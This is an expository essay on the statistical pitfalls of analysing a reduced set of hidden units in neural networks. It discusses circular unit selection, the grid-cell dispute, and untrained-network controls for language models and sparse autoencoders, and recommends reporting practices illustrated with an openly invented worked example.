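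The discarded units seem to have contributed to VGG-19's accuracy. When only the selected units passed on their activations, top-1 accuracy fell from over 70 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. The network reduced to the units selected for animals also became prone to labelling other things as animals, which accounted for 30 per cent of its serious errors on non-animal images, compared with 5 per cent for the original network.

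Tarigopula and colleagues also conclude that the network already gives the relevant features about the right strength, so researchers need only filter out the rest. Their main evidence is that adjusting the strength of each kept unit worsened predictions on the test images. But one would also expect this result from fitting several hundred strengths to ratings of only 96 images. Filtering is also a form of adjustment because, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, selecting units means giving each one a weight of zero or one.

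In one analysis, Tarigopula and colleagues selected units and tested them on the same images to see how closely the network could be made to fit each brain region. They acknowledge that this causes overfitting. For a region associated with faces, the best fit to one set of images used seven of the 1,000 output units: those for geysers, volcanoes, killer whales, steel arch bridges, steam locomotives, electric locomotives and strainers. They warn against inferring that the region responds to these things, and suggest that the seven units just happen to track its activity.

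They do treat the number of units kept for each region as meaningful, because it correlated at 0.52 between the two sets of images. With only eight regions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

### Grid-like units in networks that navigate

A researcher can also build in the hoped-for structure before there are any units to select. The best-documented dispute about this concerns grid cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice of places. They help animals keep track of their position from their own movements, which is called path integration.

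Several groups trained networks on path integration and found hidden units whose activity, mapped over the floor of a simulated room, also formed a hexagonal lattice. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues report in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such units develop in networks trained on this task with non-negative activations. If the task alone produced the lattice, that would be strong evidence about why brains have grid cells.

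In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often this happens. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few had grid-like units. The criterion was generous, since a network counted if just one unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry. If a random blotchy map reached the threshold once in 1,000 times, a network with 4,096 independent units of this kind would have at least one "grid cell" in 98 per cent of cases, and a figure showing only its best unit would look convincing.

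Whether grids appeared depended on how the networks had to report their position. Networks that gave coordinates did not develop grids, nor did networks whose outputs each peaked at one place and faded smoothly around it. Grids appeared, under particular settings, when each output had a peak surrounded by a ring of lower values. The width of that peak also determined the spacing of the grid. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs varied widths and several peaks each, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position equally well but developed no grids.

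Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that their theory already predicted this, and that grids emerge robustly exactly where it says they should. The answer came in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues. They argue that the theory is about the outputs that researchers choose, not about path integration. It looks for hidden maps *g* that best reconstruct the desired outputs *P*, by minimising

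‖*P* − *gg*<sup>T</sup>*P*‖²

plus a term that can penalise negative activations. Nothing in this expression represents movement. Networks that receive no information about movement can develop grids too, if they learn to reproduce the same outputs.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute how well the theory predicts success. In one search within the settings where the theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard grid-forming network, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting point did badly. Many networks scored no higher than smoothed random noise.

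Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, take a middle position. The need for finely tuned settings doesn't rule the models out, in their view, because the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned about the choice of outputs, because a simple peak fits real place cells better than a peak with a ring. But they also report that models without path integration produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, a pattern nobody has observed in animals, and that adding path integration aligns the lattices. Path integration therefore seems to help organise grid cells, even though it doesn't produce them by itself.

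The dispute is about the choice of training target, but choosing units can be circular in the same way. If a network's target outputs make lattices likely, finding a lattice is weak evidence that the task requires one. Similarly, if units were selected for symmetry, finding symmetry among them is weak evidence that the layer is symmetric. Testing on held-out inputs would not have settled the dispute, because a real grid unit has the same map on every new walk through the room.

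### Accurate subnetworks inside random ones

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed that selecting among random individual weights can by itself produce an accurate network. They gave a large image classifier fixed random weights, then used labelled images to choose which connections to keep to reduce the error. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but matched its accuracy on ImageNet.

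This is possible because a large random network contains so many combinations of connections to choose from. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have about a million subsets, and the sum of at least one subset will usually fall within a hundred-thousandth of a modest value such as 0.5. A search can therefore approximate the weights it needs without training, by choosing which random connections to keep.

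The subnetwork works on new images, so it passes the test that the selection from pure noise failed. But the complete random network had not learned to recognise anything. A selected subnetwork's success is therefore poor evidence that the complete network performed the same computation, especially if the search used the correct answers. The circuit for a nonsense task in the LessWrong post is a similar case.

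Most importance scores allow far less freedom. There are about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> ways to keep 20 units out of 1,000, but once a researcher has chosen a score that doesn't depend on the structure of interest, only one of them is left. The researcher can still change the score, the cut-off or the layer. Trying different subsets until the hoped-for structure appears is much closer to what Ramanujan and colleagues did.

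Untrained networks can also mislead in less extreme ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard methods found signs of social judgement in the brain of a dead salmon. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the error with BERT, a language model, using random weights instead of trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its activations did better than chance.

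Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The paper describes other cases as harder, because the effect is well above chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Random weights pass on structure from the inputs, as in the untrained digit network that Rauber and colleagues plotted. Units selected from such a network could also separate the digits in new images, but this would not be evidence of learning.

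### When is selection harmless?

Selecting units is not wrong in itself. Even a plot of every unit in a layer leaves out the other layers and shows responses only to the inputs that someone chose. Training from a new random start also puts similar hidden units in different positions, so researchers have to choose units by what they do rather than by a fixed rule such as "always look at unit 12". Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, make a similar point about electrical recordings of the brain. Researchers use the data to choose which part of a recording to analyse because responses vary between experiments, and a window fixed in advance can miss a real effect.

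Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider selection perfectly justified if the criterion is independent of the result when there is no real effect. For example, in the noise layer, keeping the 20 units with the highest variance leaves the groups about 1.4 within-group standard deviations apart, exactly as with random units. A unit's variance contains no information about which inputs belong to which group, so choosing by variance cannot favour the split.

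However, a selection rule can easily seem independent when it is not. Suppose a noise layer has 1,000 units, and the researcher records their responses to 80 animals and 20 vehicles. Keeping the units with the highest average activity is neutral if the average runs over all 100 inputs. But if the researcher first averages within each class and then adds the two means, the vehicle mean counts as much as the animal mean although it is noisier. The 20 highest-scoring units will then tend to be ones whose vehicle mean is high by chance, and they will appear to respond more strongly to vehicles by about 0.36 standard deviations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging.

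Whether a criterion is independent also depends on the claim. Units chosen for how much they help to name shapes cannot be used to show that the layer is organised by shape. Finding that the same units arrange the images by size would be more informative, provided size was unrelated to shape in those images, because the ranking did not favour size. That finding would still apply only to the kept units, not to the whole layer.

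Some claims don't require units to be chosen independently of the property being studied. To show that a network contains a unit for beds, a researcher has to search for one, and it doesn't matter how unusual the unit is. A unit found this way may have responded to beds by chance, so the researcher still has to check that it responds to new pictures of beds.

### Could the claim have failed?

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses and say what they would expect to see if those hypotheses were false. They accept intuition and striking pictures as sources of hypotheses, but not as tests of them. They warn that pictures of single units encourage people to assume that a unit represents the whole network. An analysis that shows only the important units encourages people to assume the same about the selected units as a group.

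The claim that removing unimportant units reveals a network's hidden symmetry is not testable if the researcher can respond to every disorderly picture by trying another importance score. A researcher could test it by comparing the important units of image-drawing networks with randomly selected ones, provided they fix the score, the number of units and the measure of symmetry in advance.

Suppose a researcher predicts that the units that best separate the two groups will separate them better than random units do. This prediction is precise, since it specifies a score and a comparison, but it would almost certainly hold on the inputs used for selection, even in pure noise. Testing it therefore requires inputs independent of those used for selection. Both the defence of selection and the demand for falsifiable claims support this requirement, though the defence alone does not address a researcher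 who keeps changing the claim.

By this standard, the broad claim that path integration generically produces grid cells was a good hypothesis, and the results from the 11,000 networks are strong evidence against it. Tarigopula and colleagues' prediction that selected units would match human judgements on new images could also have failed, but it held. Their stronger claim about the strength of the network's features has not had an equally demanding test. Such a test would need enough rated images to fit the strengths of several hundred units reliably, so that a failure to improve the predictions would be informative.

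## How should an analysis on a reduced set of units be carried out and reported?

A trustworthy analysis depends largely on making each decision before seeing results that could influence it. The steps below apply to omission.

1. State the claim and choose a number that measures it. A number can fall short of a prediction, which a plot judged by eye rarely does. It must not improve merely because information has gone. Physicists usually require a simplified description of a system to predict its own future, but in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) a description that turned every state into zero passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Keeping a single symmetric unit would likewise give perfect symmetry. The researcher therefore also has to record how much of the layer is left, for instance as a share of its variance.
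2. Fix the importance score and the cut-off rule before drawing anything. If the score uses ablation, fix the replacement value too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely different verdicts on the same neurons.
3. Score the units on one set of inputs, then draw and measure them on another. Units that scored well by luck will lose their advantage on the second set. A researcher who also wants to label the units and test the labels needs a third set.
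4. Print the picture of the full layer beside the reduced one, with the same inputs, colour scale and settings. Otherwise readers cannot see what the removal changed.
5. Compute the measure at every retention level, from one unit to the whole layer. This shows whether the result depends on one convenient cut-off.
6. At each level, draw many random selections of the same size and plot their range, which shows what the score adds to having fewer units.
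7. Analyse the removed units by themselves. Draw them, measure them, and ablate them all together. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, warns that an ablation without effect may mean that the network spreads the information over many units. Similarly, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cautions that a small selection of neurons can predict something well without being the only selection that does.

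The choices in the second step can determine the conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched the language model GPT-2 small for the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. He varied seven analytic choices, using only options from published software, and fixed his analysis plan in advance. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He then summarised each circuit in a short standard statement about where the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread, and 73 per cent of pairs of statements disagreed. In the most common statement, the behaviour arose in the early layers, and in the second most common, it arose in the late layers.

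Mahale's study also shows why random selections must match the targeted one in size. Among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of the discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 42 per cent of the random ones. With all sizes pooled, random circuits disagreed in 68 per cent of pairs and looked more consistent than the discovered ones, because large random circuits touch every component of the model and so always lead to the same statement. He studied circuits of connections in one model on one task, so the percentages may not carry over to selections of units.

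A published analysis should give the size of the layer, the number of units kept, the importance score, the cut-off rule, the inputs used at each stage, and every alternative the researcher tried. If several selections fit the claim equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, so a researcher can browse hundreds of pictures, then commit to a procedure and test the resulting idea on a network trained from a new random start.

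### A worked example with 200 units

All the numbers in this example are invented. A network sorts photographs, and the researcher claims that one of its layers, with 200 units, responds in the same way to a photograph and to its mirror image. For each unit *i*, let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the correlation between its activations on a set of photographs and on their mirror images, and let *V*<sub>i</sub> be the variance of its activation. The researcher uses two measures of symmetry:

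- the mean of *r*<sub>i</sub>, which ignores how strongly each unit varies;
- the pooled symmetry, Σ<sub>i</sub> *V*<sub>i</sub>*r*<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> *V*<sub>i</sub>, in which units count in proportion to their variance, as they do in distances.

In networks A and B, the researcher keeps the 40 units whose ablation does the most damage on 500 photographs. In network C, the researcher breaks the rules by keeping the 40 units with the highest *r*<sub>i</sub> on only 20 photographs. All other measurements use 400 held-out photographs.

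| Measure | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean *r*, all 200 units | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean *r*, 40 kept units, scoring photographs | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Mean *r*, 40 kept units, held-out photographs | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Mean *r*, middle 95% of random selections of 40 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Mean *r*, 160 removed units | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
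| Pooled symmetry, all 200 units | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

In network A, selecting units by score adds nothing. The kept units are symmetric, but so are the removed ones, and about 8 per cent of random selections are at least as symmetric. The claim about the layer holds, but it could have been illustrated with any 40 units.

In network B, selecting units by score makes visible a structure that is also measurable in the full layer. None of 999 random selections comes near 0.80, so the kept units are unusual. The pooled symmetry is already 0.76 in the full layer, because these 40 units hold 95 per cent of its variance. The other 160 are weak and irregular, and the symmetry was hard to see because they filled four fifths of the figure. Since later layers could still amplify weak activations, the researcher also fixes all 160 units at their means at once, and accuracy falls by less than a point.

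The retention curve for network B supports this reading. Mean *r* stays at 0.80 up to 40 units, then falls to about 0.43 at 80 units, 0.30 at 120 and 0.20 at 200. Over the same range, pooled symmetry falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, so the finding does not depend on the cut-off.

In network C, the selection creates the apparent structure. A correlation of about 0.2 estimated from 20 photographs has a typical error of 0.22, and the highest fifth of such errors average about 0.31. Adding that to 0.2 gives the 0.51 found on the scoring photographs. On new photographs the correlation drops to 0.21, no better than random.

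Held-out photographs would not catch every case. Suppose a network D matches B in every row except the last, because its 160 removed units hold 80 per cent of the variance. Its pooled symmetry is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. The 40 kept units are symmetric, and the network may well rely on them, but the layer as a whole is not. A reader who saw only the 40 maps could not tell B from D.

### Untrained networks as a control

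Photographs resemble their mirror images because skies stay at the top and faces are roughly symmetric, so even units with random weights would have *r* above zero. If untrained copies of network A also had a mean *r* of 0.60, its symmetry would come from the photographs and the architecture rather than from training.

To check this, the researcher repeats the whole procedure, including the selection of units, on networks with the same architecture and random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the 5 per cent level. An untrained network performs at chance, so ablation can hardly make it worse and the ranking is mostly noise. To avoid this problem, the researcher can train only the last layer and leave the others random, or use a score that does not depend on the network's answers.

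*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies such a control to three claims about language models. Classifiers trained on BERT's activations distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than chance at every layer. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies, although the later layers were starting to score higher. For parts of speech, only the middle layers outperformed the randomised copies. For geographic location, the last layers of Pythia-160M clearly outperformed them, though the vectors that represent the input words already contained much of this information.

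Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models, have done worst on this control. A sparse autoencoder has many more internal units, called latents, than the layer it describes, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model then described what activated each latent, and a test measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. The scores fell to near chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the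 test does respond to a complete lack of structure in the input.

However, the latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the latents are as well as how easy they are to describe.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the trained language model. In one version, the latents' directions had to stay close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored close to a fully trained autoencoder on how easy the latents were to describe (0.87 against 0.90), finding concepts in single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A cosine similarity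 of 0.8 still leaves considerable room to learn, and versions with completely fixed directions did worse, scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. The result casts more doubt on the tests than on the autoencoders, because it shows that good scores do not require freely learned directions.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, chiefly the most frequent ones. Explained variance, like CKA, can therefore be high even when much has been lost.

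Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in the individual dimensions of three language models. When the weights were random, none of the 175 features reached the threshold in two models and 11 did in the third, although the study tested only one random version of each model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that autoencoders with fixed random parts are also markedly worse than trained ones at controlling a known circuit.

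One untrained network is too few for a comparison, because untrained networks differ from one another. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) measures the geometry of small networks by the size of structures called simplicial complexes. The sizes varied widely between random starts, and for one architecture five of twelve were larger than in the trained network. The comparison can also depend on how researchers prepare the data. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), an untrained network seemed to match the first visual area of the human brain better than a trained one, but the advantage almost disappeared when researchers removed a mean profile from either the network data or the brain data.

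Passing such controls is not enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labelled the latents of sparse autoencoders by the next word they were most associated with. The labelling criterion rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless latents. But when the researchers removed each accepted latent's contribution from the model, only 45 per cent of the latents affected the prediction of the word in their label more than other predictions, compared with 0.5 per cent of control latents with similar activity. The labels were therefore informative but often unconfirmed. Some failures may be due to the removal test, which missed known effects in the larger of the two models.

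### What single-cell biology can lend

Biologists who study single cells face a similar problem. They count the RNA molecules from each gene in thousands of cells, producing a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Before looking for clusters of cells, they often keep only the genes that vary most. *A systematic evaluation of highly variable gene selection methods for single-cell RNA-sequencing* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the available methods for choosing these genes.

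The number of genes kept can change the result. In *Statistically principled feature selection for single cell transcriptomics*, a set of immune cells formed a different number of clusters with 100 genes than with the default 2,744. One gene marked a particular cluster when 100 genes were used but marked none with 2,744. Keeping too many genes could do as much harm as keeping too few, which is a good reason to show results at all retention levels. The measure of success matters too. *Characterizing efficient feature selection for single-cell expression analysis* compares 11 methods and finds that how well they pick known marker genes does not agree with how well they cluster the cells. Likewise, a score that finds recognisable hidden units may be poor at preserving how a layer arranges its inputs.

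Biologists then test which genes differ between the clusters, and this test can be circular even on fresh data. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that false positives persist when one data set defines the clusters and an independent one tests them. Suppose a gene's level follows a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and clustering splits the cells at zero. Each new cell's own level determines its cluster, so the means of the two new groups will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations even though there is only one kind of cell.

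There are two main remedies:

- Data thinning splits each measurement instead of splitting the cells. If a cell has 12 molecules from a gene, a coin toss for each might put seven in one table and five in another. When the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the two parts are independent, so a biologist can find clusters in one table and test them in the other. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, extend this to other distributions and use it to check clusters and principal components.
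- Selective inference uses all the data and corrects the test. It asks how often a difference this large would arise among data sets that would have given the same clusters. In the bell-curve example, a gap of 1.6 is then quite ordinary. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, worked this out for a common clustering method and tried it on handwritten digits as well as cells.

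Neither remedy transfers easily to hidden units. A molecule count is a random sample from a cell, but a trained network normally gives exactly the same activation for the same input, so there is no measurement noise to split. Selective inference needs a model of the data, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) assumes a multivariate normal distribution, which ReLU units with many exact zeros do not follow. Even for cells, *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) warns that applying these splits implicitly assumes that the data contain no clusters, and that the theory needed to avoid this assumption is still missing.

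A difference in mean activation also doesn't show that the inputs form clusters. If a unit's activation varies smoothly over the inputs and the researcher cuts the range in half, the halves will differ in mean activation because of how they were chosen. A claim about clusters requires a gap in the range where few inputs fall.

*ClusterDE* offers a third idea from biology that suits that question better. It generates artificial cells that form a single cluster but keep the means, variances and correlations of the real genes, then runs the same analysis on them. A researcher could generate artificial rows of *H* in the same way, apply the same unit selection and clustering to the real and artificial tables, and check whether the gap is wider in the real one.

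Researchers studying neural networks also have an advantage over biologists, because they can test any unit directly by ablation. However, hidden units do not keep their identity between training runs as genes do between people, so researchers cannot build a list of trusted marker units.

### Showing every unit without showing them equally

Instead of deleting units, which is drastic, a researcher can shade each activation map by the unit's importance, or weight each unit's term in the squared distance by its importance. This avoids a sharp cut-off and keeps the less important maps faintly visible. But shading does not reduce the number of maps to read, and any bias in the importance score carries over to the weighted distance. Held-out inputs and random controls, such as shuffling the same importance weights among the units, are therefore still necessary.

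Merging near-duplicate units shortens the figure without relying on importance. Replacing *c* units that have identical columns with one copy multiplied by √*c* leaves every straight-line distance unchanged, because the factor makes the copy's squared differences *c* times as large. Without the factor, the group's share of the distances would shrink. A unit that is the exact negative of another can join the group after its sign is switched.

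Merging imperfect copies removes some of their variance. The average of five standardised columns that all correlate with one another at 0.95 has 96 per cent of the variance of one column. The missing 4 per cent may be noise, or it may be the weak second feature that distinguishes the copies, so the researcher should plot what the merging removed. The researcher should also fix the merging threshold in advance, since unit A may resemble B and B resemble C while A and C differ noticeably.

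Projection goes further and replaces units with directions that combine many of them. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested it on a bank of artificial filters built so that their responses varied with the spacing, angle and phase of stripes. PCA found spacing and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions that need not be at right angles, found all three, while two other methods found none.

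They then examined the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, for seven properties that earlier work on its units had led them to expect. ICA recovered all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. Dey and colleagues identified the properties by looking at generated images, and acknowledge that people notice a change more readily when they expect it. Projection keeps information from every unit, but the directions it finds depend on the method and can be hard to name. Keeping only the leading directions also discards whatever varies little.

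Directions may be better things to select than single units, because a single unit can mix features. Suppose one unit computes *f* + *g* and another computes *f* − *g*, where *f* and *g* are unrelated features. No selection of these units isolates *f*, but half their sum equals *f*. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* urges researchers to study properties that exist across many neurons. It proposes comparing the effect of zeroing a direction that represents curves with the effect of zeroing single curve-selective units. If zeroing the direction harms the recognition of round objects more than zeroing any one of those units does, the network relies more on the direction.

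However, there is a reason to use units as axes. A ReLU layer applies its function to each unit separately, so rotating the activations before that step would change what the network computes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also cites an essay from the company Goodfire arguing that many individual neurons in language models are already interpretable. Whether units or directions give the better description may depend on the layer, so the test of curve directions against curve units could be run on each one.

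Choosing directions is also a form of selection, so a researcher who keeps ten of 200 components because they look orderly needs the same safeguards as one who keeps ten units. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls that suit this case. One draws random directions with the same covariance as the layer's activations, to test whether any typical direction would do as well. The other shuffles the labels and repeats the fitting, to test whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect.
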